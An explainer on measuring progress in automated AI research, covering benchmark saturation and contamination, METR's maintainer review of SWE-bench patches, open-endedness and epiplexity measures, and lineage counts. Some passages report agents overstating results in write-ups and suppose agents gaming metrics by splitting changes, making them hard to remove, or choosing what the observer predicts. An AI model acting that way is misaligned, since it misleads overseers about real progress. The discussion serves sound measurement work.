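# How to measure progress when AI systems automate AI research

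## What progress means here, and why benchmarks are not enough

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. The companies that build the most advanced models now give much of this work to AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas.

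Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, and more capable successors can then do more of the research. AISI notes that people often reserve the term for the extreme case where no human takes part. The wider sense suits measurement better, because the loop can operate while people are still involved. The idea is old. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

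Their report came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants disagreed about whether automation will make AI progress speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues also judge that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast this automation. AISI worries that AI progress could outpace efforts to measure what new systems can do and how dangerous they are.

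### One turn of the cycle

Most AI research repeats a short cycle of proposing a change, implementing it, running an experiment, judging the outcome, and keeping or discarding the change. For example, a team may want to train a language model to the same quality with less computing power. Someone proposes changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections a model makes during training. An engineer writes the code, and the team trains two small models, one with the change and one without. The team then compares their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the improvement looks real, the team uses the change in the next large model. If not, the team logs it as a failure, which may still shape the next proposal.

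Agents are most advanced in the middle of this cycle. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research engineers, who implement, monitor and debug experiments, and research scientists, who propose hypotheses, interpret surprising results, rank ideas and allocate compute. In mid-2025, AI was most useful for the engineers' work, especially coding. According to AISI, a similar division still held in November 2026, with people setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue.

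Judging is no longer a purely human step, though. AI companies use language models at massive scale to grade solutions and filter training data, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that already carries out the whole research cycle. It generates ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions, so this is good evidence that a system can complete the cycle, but rather weak evidence that the research it produces is valuable.

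Agents did worse on a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

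### Four things called progress

Progress in automated research can mean four things. The first is more research, such as more experiments, code and papers. The second is more or better results, such as a training method that still works when another team tries it. The third is that the resulting models are more capable. The fourth is second-order improvement, which means that the system doing the research has become better at producing further improvements.

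A hypothetical laboratory shows how activity can increase without progress. In spring, its researchers try 100 changes to their training recipe, none of which really helps. Training is noisy, and the laboratory counts a change as a success whenever the new model beats the old one by a margin that chance alone produces one time in twenty, so it logs about five useless changes as improvements. In summer, the laboratory hands the work to agents, which try 1,000 changes drawn from the same stock of ideas. These are useless too, and the laboratory logs about fifty of them as improvements.

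Experiments are up tenfold, and so are reported successes. Then the laboratory repeats the fifty successful experiments from new random starting points, and two or three succeed again, as many as we would expect by chance. It trains a full-size model with all fifty changes, and the model does no better than its predecessor on tasks that nobody had used before. It puts the new model in charge of the autumn's experiments, on the same budget, and the results are just like summer's. The agents did nothing wrong or dishonest, but the laboratory was counting reported successes, which agents can easily multiply by running more experiments.

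Results, capability and second-order improvement don't always improve together either. A method that works on small models may do nothing at full scale, so research results can improve without making the models better. A new model may know more medicine than its predecessor but still propose the same experiments. Second-order improvement, meaning a greater capacity to make further improvements, matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to observe because it only shows in what the next round of research produces.

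Real figures can be confused in the same way. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the informal research updates of a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa works out what this implies for uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. Under standard economic assumptions, he finds that coding agents alone plausibly give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above two. This is a lower bound, and the true figure could be much higher. But eight times as much merged code does not mean an uplift of eight, and even a firm figure for uplift would measure the output of individual researchers rather than how fast Anthropic's models improve.

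### What a benchmark does

Benchmarks are the usual alternative to counting activity. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is external if the system being measured did not write the tasks or the rule and cannot change them. Every model attempts the same tasks, and anyone with access can repeat the test. The score is a proxy, meaning a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure what they care about.

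SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, is a good example. It contains 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source software projects, all of which human programmers have already fixed. According to Epoch AI, a model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch. The benchmark's software then runs one set of tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and another set that passed before and should still pass. The score is the share of issues for which the patch passes both sets.

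Benchmarks are cheap, objective and repeatable, but four problems make them inadequate as the only measure of automated research. Some of these problems are easier to address than others.

Once the leading models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, a better model has little room to score higher. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives as its prime example GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that took a remarkably long time to saturate. Most of the remaining room can disappear with a single new model. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of many threads in a long text, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

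The obvious remedy is harder tests. Older benchmarks were text-only, quick to do, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts, and Epoch AI suggests making harder ones by giving up at least one of these properties. Some newer tests can also measure progress beyond the human level. PostTrainBench, for instance, measures how well an AI system can carry out the later stages of another model's training, and systems can score above its human baseline.

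Benchmarks with long tasks take a lot of time and money to build. If each of fifty tasks takes a specialist 32 hours, and two specialists are timed on each, the suite requires 3,200 hours of expert work before any model is tested. Models keep improving in the meantime. Existing benchmarks also leave gaps. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of none for the upper half of the research job, which they call "ideation" and "strategy and leadership". Owen and Bye's test has since begun to cover ideation.

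Test material also leaks into training data, and a model that has already read the answer can recall it. Toner and colleagues point out that realistic settings for research tasks are either company property, which outsiders cannot use, or public, in which case they may end up in the training data. The test by Owen and Bye only works on models that have never seen the human technique, so it stops working as newer models learn about it. Two newer models that already knew of the technique scored higher, but the improvement could come from memory rather than invention.

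### Passing the test and doing the work

SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge whether a code change is good enough to accept, a decision that a person normally makes. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by five models, the newest from the second half of 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

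Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches.

Even after that allowance, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a short round of comments might fix. Others had passed the tests despite breaking code elsewhere in the project or not properly fixing the original fault.

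METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise and resubmit, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favours the models. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI has found that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and a different, equally valid solution fails them. METR looked for such cases and found one among 27 issues.

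The estimate of the gap's size is more reliable than the estimate of its trend. The gap appeared in all three projects. METR also estimates that the maintainers' verdict improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5. For models that led the field at release, the estimate drops to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend matters most for measuring progress, because a constant gap can be allowed for and does little harm to comparisons over time. Those comparisons would become unreliable if the gap kept growing because developers steer by the score, which is called proxy drift. METR's data don't show whether the gap is constant or growing in this way.

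Fixing bugs in open-source libraries is a small part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks, to show which ones a rising benchmark score covers. According to the paper, forecasters without such a list are prone to "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

### When the system writes the tests

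Toner and colleagues list designing benchmarks among the things research scientists do, so automating AI research includes automating the creation of tests. This has already begun. One company employee at their workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with a built-in reward) for training future models. The AI Scientist also reviews its own papers.

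If an agent drafts 1,000 test problems and, for quality control, discards every one whose answer it cannot confirm, it keeps only problems it can already solve. It then scores close to 100%, and a successor that can solve the discarded problems scores no higher. A model that judges research has a similar weakness if it shares the blind spots of the model that did the research. Owen and Bye found that their agents' write-ups overstated the results. An outside researcher can check a write-up against the experiments, but if agents decided what to keep by reading their own write-ups, the exaggeration would carry into the next round.

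Effort and money can hold off the other problems, at least for a while, by providing harder tests, secret tests, or maintainers' verdicts in place of automatic scores. They help much less with this problem, because more tests from the same source repeat the same omissions. Human judges are only a partial remedy, as their standards can change too. METR notes that this may happen to maintainers as agents write and review more of the code.

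Chess suggests that it may be possible to judge novelty and improvement without an external benchmark, though something would still have to come from outside the loop. Two versions of a chess program can play each other without any test positions, and a long enough match shows which is stronger, because the rules stay the same and neither program can alter them. AI research has no such fixed rules. Researchers decide what counts as a good result, and more and more of the researchers are programs. Research on open-endedness offers a way to judge a stream of results without a task list, by whether an observer finds it both hard to predict and possible to learn from, but somebody still has to supply the observer.

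The outside check has to work as an anchor. An anchor is a test, a judge or an earlier version of the system that people freeze, never use for selection, and hold back to check the other measures. The invented laboratory's anchor was a set of tasks that nobody had used before, and testing on them showed that its fifty improvements were noise. If the laboratory had let the agents pick their changes by their scores on those tasks, its log would have looked better, but the tasks could no longer have served as an anchor.

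## Testing a stream of results for novelty and learnability

The study of open-endedness began in artificial life, where researchers try to reproduce in software the way evolution keeps producing new kinds of organism. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea in a way that also covers machine learning. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is novel and learnable. Artifacts are the system's outputs, such as papers, programs or trained models. The observer is a person or a model that studies the earlier artifacts and tries to predict later ones.

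One of their examples is a research laboratory, where the artifacts are papers and the observer is a research student elsewhere. The papers are novel if, however much the student has read, more surprising ones are still to come. They are learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones. The researcher Lisa Soros has described this combination as being "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

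### The two conditions

In a stream of artifacts, X_t is the t-th to appear. An observer who has studied the first t artifacts predicts a later one, X_T, and a loss function measures the prediction's error. Hughes and colleagues write this loss as ℓ(t, T), so ℓ(3, 7) is the loss on the seventh artifact for an observer who has studied the first three.

Any single loss depends partly on chance, so the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)]. In principle, you could estimate it by running many identical copies of the system and averaging their losses. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) restates the definition so that it also averages over the observer's randomness. This matters if the observer is a language model, which may give different answers to the same question.

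The condition for novelty is:

For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every later artifact there is a still later one that the observer would predict worse. The loss doesn't have to rise at every step, so easier artifacts can come in between as long as a harder one always follows eventually.

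The condition for learnability is:

For every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays the same, and an observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts must always predict it better than one who has seen fewer. This is demanding because each extra artifact has to help predict every future one.

### Filling in a table of losses

To turn the definition into a measurement, somebody has to choose the artifacts, the observer and the loss. Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent some of its own, and find those novel and learnable.

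Suppose a laboratory's agents write a report on every change they make to a training recipe, and the staff collect the reports into monthly batches. The staff use a language model that has never seen the laboratory's work as an observer. They train it on the batches in order and save a copy after each one. Each saved copy then predicts all the later batches word by word, without learning from them, by giving a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual word a probability of p, the loss for that word is log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three. The staff average the loss over all the words in a batch.

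The results, which are invented, look like this:

| Batches studied | Loss on batch 2 | Loss on batch 3 | Loss on batch 4 | Loss on batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 2 | – | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 2.3 |

The observer's knowledge is fixed within each row, and the target batch is fixed within each column. The copy that has studied only batch 1 has a loss of 2.0 bits per word on batch 2, rising to 2.6, 3.1 and 3.7 on the next three batches, so the stream looks novel. The loss on batch 4 falls from 3.1 after one batch of study to 2.7 after two and 2.2 after three, so the stream also looks learnable. With those two extra batches of study, the probability that the observer assigns to the right word in batch 4 rises from about one in nine to about one in five.

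Some of that improvement could come from the model learning the reports' format. The staff can check this by training another copy on the same quantity of reports from a different project and measuring how far its loss falls.

The diagonal gives the loss on the next batch for an observer that has seen every earlier batch. Here it runs from 2.0 to 2.3. Neither condition restricts it, so both could hold while the diagonal fell towards zero. A well-informed reader would then find each month's work more predictable than the last.

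Published applications of the definition don't always fill in the full table. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The agent is the observer, the teammates that the method generates are the artifacts, and the loss is how much worse the team does than the teammate would with its ideal partner. The paper argues that novelty holds by construction, because the method builds each new teammate to be as hard as possible for the current agent. But a row compares how hard successive teammates are for the same earlier agent, and a teammate that is hard for the current agent need not be harder for that earlier agent than previous teammates were. For learnability, the paper relies on the agent's rising scores with a separate test set of teammates, not with the system's own later artifacts. It also reports that the peak loss from new teammates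 declines over the rounds in most tasks, but that result concerns the diagonal, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim of novelty.

### Repetition, noise and changing channels

Three duller streams show what the two conditions rule out. In the first, the agents submit the same reports every month. In the second, the reports are random strings of sixteen equally likely symbols. In the third they are random strings again, but each month the agents pick new frequencies for the symbols at random. The figures are again invented:

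| Stream | Loss on batches 2, 3, 4 and 5 after studying one batch | Loss on batch 4 after studying 1, 2 and 3 batches | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 3.7 | 3.1, 2.7, 2.2 | yes | yes |
| Repetition | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | no | at first |
| Noise | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 4.3, 4.1, 4.0 | no | at first |
| Switching noise | 4.6, 4.2, 4.9, 4.4 | 4.9, 4.7, 5.0 | in places | no |

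The observer soon memorizes the repeated reports, and no harder ones follow. Programs that seek out surprise are known to get stuck on noise, such as television static, because it never stops being surprising. Hughes and colleagues point out that static is learnable for a while, as the observer works out how often each symbol appears. After that, if there are sixteen equally likely symbols, each one takes four bits to encode however long the observer watches, and later static is no harder than earlier static.

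Their example of switching noise is a television that somebody keeps flipping to a random channel. Each change may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. In a single run, the losses along the row jump up and down, which can look like novelty. If the channels all come from one pool, averaging over many runs would even out the losses along the row, because no month is harder to predict than another on average.

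Novelty scores have been misleading in practice. *TerraLingua* (2026) compares several versions of a simulated world in which language-model agents make artifacts. Two versions, "Abundance" and "Artifact Cost", had higher rates of novelty, but their artifacts scored 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, compared with 0.73 in the "Creative" version. The paper attributes the extra novelty to noisier generation. In the "Creative" version, agents more often extended and refined existing artifacts.

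Reports with growing amounts of noise can meet both conditions even if the agents discover nothing. Suppose the reports follow a fixed template, and the agents pad them with more random strings every month. The observer gets a little better at predicting the template with each batch, so the columns fall. The padding makes each batch harder to predict than the one before, so the rows rise. The table then looks like the one for real research. Hughes and colleagues say that taking the expected loss removes pure chance in principle. It doesn't with the logarithmic loss used here, because unpredictable text has a high expected loss however many copies of the system you average over. They also suggest subtracting an estimate of the randomness, which would work only if somebody can tell randomness from structure.

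### Measuring structure separately from noise

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a second version of their definition, based on compression. The observer uses what it has learned from earlier artifacts to compress a new one into as few bits as possible, and the number of bits replaces the loss. The stream is novel if there is always some later artifact that takes an observer with fixed knowledge more bits to compress, and learnable if a longer history always reduces the number of bits. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. With a logarithmic loss, the two versions are nearly the same, since the best code for a word of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

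Compression adds the useful option of discarding detail. The observer can limit how much error it will accept when it unpacks the artifact, so a report's exact wording need not be preserved. The number of bits then depends on that limit, so each cell of the table holds a curve of bits against permitted error.

Compressed noise still takes up space, however. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split the bits into two parts. Consider a program P that predicts the data X and has to run within a fixed time limit. A complete description of the data consists of the program itself plus the bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict:

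|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity of the data is |P|, the length of the program that makes this total smallest among all programs that meet the time limit. It measures the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the same observer. Padding a report with random strings increases the time-bounded entropy and leaves the epiplexity almost unchanged.

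Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final level. If a model's loss on four successive items is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the final level is 2 and the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Data scores high when the loss declines slowly over a long stretch. Repetition scores low because the loss drops almost at once, as does noise, because the loss never drops. A more rigorous method, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, typically takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimate is usually several times larger than the rigorous one, but both rank datasets in much the same order, so comparisons between datasets are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

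They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. A language model had to predict the state of a row after 48 steps from its starting state. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the model learned the task quickly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, so entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced both, and the loss kept falling slowly during training. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, so neither program length nor computing used would have distinguished them.

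Finzi and colleagues applied epiplexity to training data rather than to research results. They also define a version that starts from a model that has already learned something, which a stream of research would need because each batch should count only for what it adds. Faster approximations need to be used with care. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), Zhang and Levin (2026) have turned epiplexity into "learnable novelty", a quantity that a model can be trained to increase. It is computed from a spectrum, roughly a list of how strongly the data vary in different directions. *Compositional Objectives* finds that, when the total variation is fixed, learnable novelty is higher if the variation is spread more evenly. An even spread might accompany richer structure, but it isn't the same as richer structure.

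### The choice of observer

Epiplexity depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks like noise to an observer who has neither the key nor enormous computing power. The original definition also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them without being surprised. An aerospace engineering student would find them both novel and learnable.

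The paper's real example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. AlphaGo was open-ended for expert players because its moves surprised them, they improved by studying those moves, and later versions could still beat players who had learned from earlier ones. It would not remain open-ended for an average player, who eventually stops learning from such a program because its style becomes too strange. It would also not be open-ended for an observer who already knew perfect play and measured each version by its win rate against that play, because that observer would never find any version novel.

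Some researchers doubt that open-endedness can be measured objectively, partly because it depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended. That seems right, but it also means that a claim of novelty is not very informative unless the observer is identified.

Human observers have an advantage because people are the ones who want the research, and human overseers are the obvious choice if the aim is to know whether people can still follow it. But people forget what they have learned. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find them novel and learnable only until they start to forget the early ones. For example, the article on the chain rule gets harder once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is. The loss then stops falling because the reader has forgotten earlier articles,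 even though the articles still build on one another.

Models are cheaper and can be copied at any stage, but the staff have to know what a model was trained on. If its training data include the results it is supposed to predict, none of them will register as novel. The same leak spoiled Owen and Bye's test for newer models. The choice of model also affects which results count as different. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a vision-language model instead of a human viewer to look for simulations that keep producing new kinds of image. The paper acknowledges that this moves the subjective part of the judgement into the choice of representation. The score cannot distinguish two patterns that the model represents in the same way.

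Using a model with the same name does not guarantee a fixed observer either. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked language models to rank worked solutions to arithmetic problems, using services shared with other customers. When they repeated the same requests the next day, the agreement between the rankings was 0.78, below the 0.99 they required. Agreement was no better when they repeated requests on the same day, so the problem was not a gradual change in the model. Running a model on their own server helped only while the server was lightly loaded. Many of the solutions were practically tied, which would make them hard for any judge to rank, and a loss averaged over thousands of words should be steadier than a ranking. Still, a laboratory that wants to compare this year's table with last year's should keep its own copy of the model's weights and measure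 how much the loss varies when the same test is repeated.

Hughes and colleagues allow the system to be its own observer, and note that AlphaGo does something similar when it plays against itself. If the system uses the observer's verdicts to improve, they call the observer a "proxy observer", since it is no longer external. A proxy observer may guide the search well, but it can't serve as an anchor, because it helped choose the results it would be checking.

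### What a finite record can establish

The definition covers all future artifacts, but a laboratory only has past ones, so no finite record can prove or refute novelty. The hardest artifact so far may be the hardest there will ever be, and five identical batches could precede a sixth that is harder than all of them. A finite record can't prove learnability either, but it could refute it if the staff knew the expected losses exactly, because a single column that fails to fall would be enough.

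Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for a time horizon. A system is finitely open-ended if the conditions hold up to some time τ, even if they fail afterwards. Taken literally, this is still too strict, because no later artifact within the horizon can be harder than the last one. A practical alternative is to require the losses in each row to show a clear upward trend over the period.

Their example of a finite horizon is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. They judge that its novelty began to plateau after about a month of training, because both the range of tasks and the agent's neural network were limited. The original paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), reports that in tests of different model sizes, improvement had slowed for every model, but the researchers had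 not trained any of them until it stopped. Agents also scored higher with a larger network or a larger pool of tasks. The month is therefore a rough estimate based on one agent's test scores, not on an observer's predictions.

Sampling noise is a more everyday problem. A record of five batches contains ten comparisons for learnability, and a record of twenty contains 1,140. If noise reverses just one comparison in a hundred, about eleven of the 1,140 will come out wrong, and a stream that is truly learnable fails the strict test. Hughes and colleagues propose a weaker condition, in which the chance that more study fails to reduce the loss only has to stay below some small number δ:

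P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

They leave open whether δ should be the same everywhere. In the invented laboratory, the staff could use a δ of 0.05 and ignore any difference smaller than the variation between repeats of the same measurement.

The staff can average over the reports in a batch and over repeated runs of the observer, but some uncertainty remains because the laboratory has only one history. If a lucky discovery in March made all later results harder to predict, the table can't show whether the same agents would make such a discovery again. To find out, the laboratory would have to run several copies of the whole research process from the same starting point, which is expensive, though much easier with agents than with people.

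### Elaborate but useless results

Suppose all these difficulties are solved, and the agents work on an invented algebra with no known use. Every month they prove theorems that build on last month's, with longer definitions and longer proofs. An observer who has studied the first three months follows the fourth fairly easily, while one who stopped after the first month falls further behind each month. The table of losses could match the research table exactly. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system may end up producing "obscure theorems" or "useless proteins". They regard steering such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

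Their definition partly answers this, because the loss represents what the observer cares about. A research student doesn't mind failing to predict a paper's font. Likewise, the laboratory could stop scoring the observer's predictions of words and instead score its predictions of how much each reported change will cut the cost of training a standard model. The theorems about the invented algebra never cut that cost, so the observer quickly learns to predict zero. Later batches are then no harder to predict, and the stream correctly fails the novelty condition.

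The choice of loss can make a large difference even when people agree on what to predict. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being labelled a cat, and a model puts the chance at 55%. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses this example to compare how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction under three losses. The shortfall is 0.29 under a logarithmic loss and 0.245 under a squared loss, though the two scales can't be compared directly. It is zero under a loss that only counts whether the model picked the more likely label. On CIFAR-10H, a set of real images, the rankings that two such losses produced had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44. Two laboratories using different losses could therefore agree on the artifacts and the observer but disagree about which results were hard to predict.

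This answer works, but it reintroduces an external standard, because someone has to decide that training cost is what matters, pick the standard model, and run the tests. The standard still specifies less than a benchmark does, since it names a quantity without listing the tasks or the right answers, and it can apply to methods that nobody has thought of yet. But it needs the same protection as a benchmark, because agents that can choose what the observer has to predict can make almost any stream look novel.

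Even a well-chosen loss doesn't distinguish good results from bad ones, because it measures only how far a prediction missed. Suppose the agents' changes do a little more damage each month, following a pattern that a careful reader can detect. An observer with fixed knowledge predicts the damage less and less accurately, while one who keeps studying the results predicts it more accurately. The stream could therefore pass the tests for both novelty and learnability while the laboratory's models deteriorate.

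*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring progress from inside the system, by whether it learns a smaller and more reusable set of building blocks while combining them in more varied and deeper ways. The invented algebra might do very well on that measure, since a few axioms can yield endless theorems.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) instead build reward into the definition. They object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that helps it do better. They study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know at first. For any level of reward, they calculate the least information about the environment that an agent would need to reach it, and call this the bit-equivalent of that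 reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

For example, suppose a machine has eight levers, and each lever always pays its own fixed amount, a random number with endlessly many decimal places. Pulling one lever once reveals an infinite amount of information, but the agent can only use it to choose among the eight levers, and that choice takes at most three bits. The machine is therefore not open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy also construct an open-ended environment, in which every choice is a combination of features drawn from an unlimited list and the agent can always find more features worth adding. A variant shows that the reward doesn't have to grow without limit, as long as each further improvement requires more information.

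They have worked this out only for bandit problems, where the reward is part of the environment. In AI research, people have to supply the reward. The laboratory could use the measured saving in training cost, but then a discovery that made its models safer or more capable at the same cost would earn no reward.

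## Counting new and lasting results

A simpler approach is to count results. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial life have counted the lasting new things a system produces, and others later counted the new problems a system creates and then solves. A count doesn't need a trained observer, but somebody has to decide in advance what to count, and work out how many results would last by luck alone.

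### Activity and the neutral shadow

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) starts from the idea that an innovation makes a difference if it persists and stays in use. The paper divides an evolving system into components, such as genotypes (distinct genomes), and gives each one a counter that goes up by one for each time step the component exists. The activity of component i at time t, written a_i(t), is therefore its age.

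They summarise the counters with three statistics. Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present. Mean activity is the sum of all the activities divided by D(t). New activity includes only the components that have just lasted long enough to look useful, meaning those with ages between two limits, a₀ and a₁:

A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) × Σ a_i(t), over all i with a₀ ≤ a_i(t) ≤ a₁

For example, say three genotypes have ages of 2, 10 and 30, and the limits are 8 and 12. Then diversity is 3, mean activity is 14, and new activity is 10/3, or about 3.3.

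Some components last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. Whenever a creature is born or dies in the real run, a random creature in the shadow reproduces or dies. The mutation rate is the same in both, but the shadow creatures don't compete or interact, so no genotype can outlast another by being better adapted. The researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's and treat the remainder as evidence of adaptation.

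They tried this on Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which creatures fight, trade and mate. At some settings, Echo was no more active than its shadow. At others it was clearly more active, but its diversity never kept growing. The number of families in the fossil record did keep growing, so they concluded that Echo lacks something that life on Earth has. The fossil half of this comparison is less secure, because life on Earth has no shadow and they assumed instead that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which may exaggerate the growth.

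### Applying the count to code

Suppose a laboratory puts 1,000 code changes proposed by its agents into use. In each later round, the agents remove 47 changes and add 47 new ones, so the total stays at 1,000. After 50 rounds, 120 of the original changes are still in use.

To find out how many changes would have lasted by luck, the staff replay the log with the same 47 removals and 47 additions in each round, but pick the removals at random. They don't have to run any code, because the replay is only a list of names. Each original change has a 95.3% chance of surviving each round, so 1,000 × 0.953⁵⁰ ≈ 90 of them survive all fifty. The extra 30 in the real run are evidence of selection for use. The number of survivors would vary between replays with a standard deviation of about eight, so luck is a poor explanation for a gap of 30.

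This works only if the staff follow one batch of changes. The total number of changes in use would be 1,000 in both runs, because the replay copies the number of additions and removals.

Even a change that lasts may not be useful. It may last because other code depends on it, or because no agent opens the file. A harmful change that nobody notices counts as much as a good one, and halving the cost of training counts as much as tidying a comment. Some valuable work doesn't count, such as an experiment that rules out a bad idea, or a change that helps for ten rounds until a better one replaces it. Agents could also raise the count by splitting each lasting change into several, or by making their changes hard to remove.

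A newer version of the activity count keeps the forgotten files from adding to the total. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of simulated patterns that compete for a fixed amount of matter, uses two kinds of counter. One adds a component's whole mass at every step. The other goes up only when the component's share of the population is growing, so it adds nothing during long periods of stasis. A laboratory could likewise credit a change only while the amount of code that depends on that change is growing.

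### Following lineages

*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the shadow with a persistence filter. The filter labels every component at a given time, passes each label on to the component's descendants, and keeps only the components that still have living descendants t generations later. In the laboratory, the filter would still credit a change after a better version replaced it, as long as the staff record which change the new version came from.

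The filter is easier to build than a shadow, which requires finding every point where the system selects and replacing it with a random choice. But the filter doesn't fully remove luck. In a well-mixed population of N asexual creatures with no selection, it typically takes about 2N generations before all living members descend from one member of the original population. Until then, several lineages pass the filter by chance. A longer filter removes more of them, so comparisons between systems need the same filter length t.

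Dolson and colleagues then calculate four measures from the components that pass. In the example below, A and B passed last time, and A, C and D pass now. C had also passed once, much earlier.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Number of components that pass now but did not pass last time | 2 (C and D) |
| Novelty | Number of components that pass now and never passed before | 1 (D) |
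| Complexity | Largest number of meaningful sites in any component that passes | 12, if A, C and D have 7, 9 and 12 |
| Ecology | −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is component c's share of the total | 1.5 bits, if the shares are 50%, 25% and 25% |

A component is novel here if it is new to the record, even if an observer could easily have predicted it. A site in a genome is meaningful if removing it or replacing it with something inert lowers the creature's fitness.

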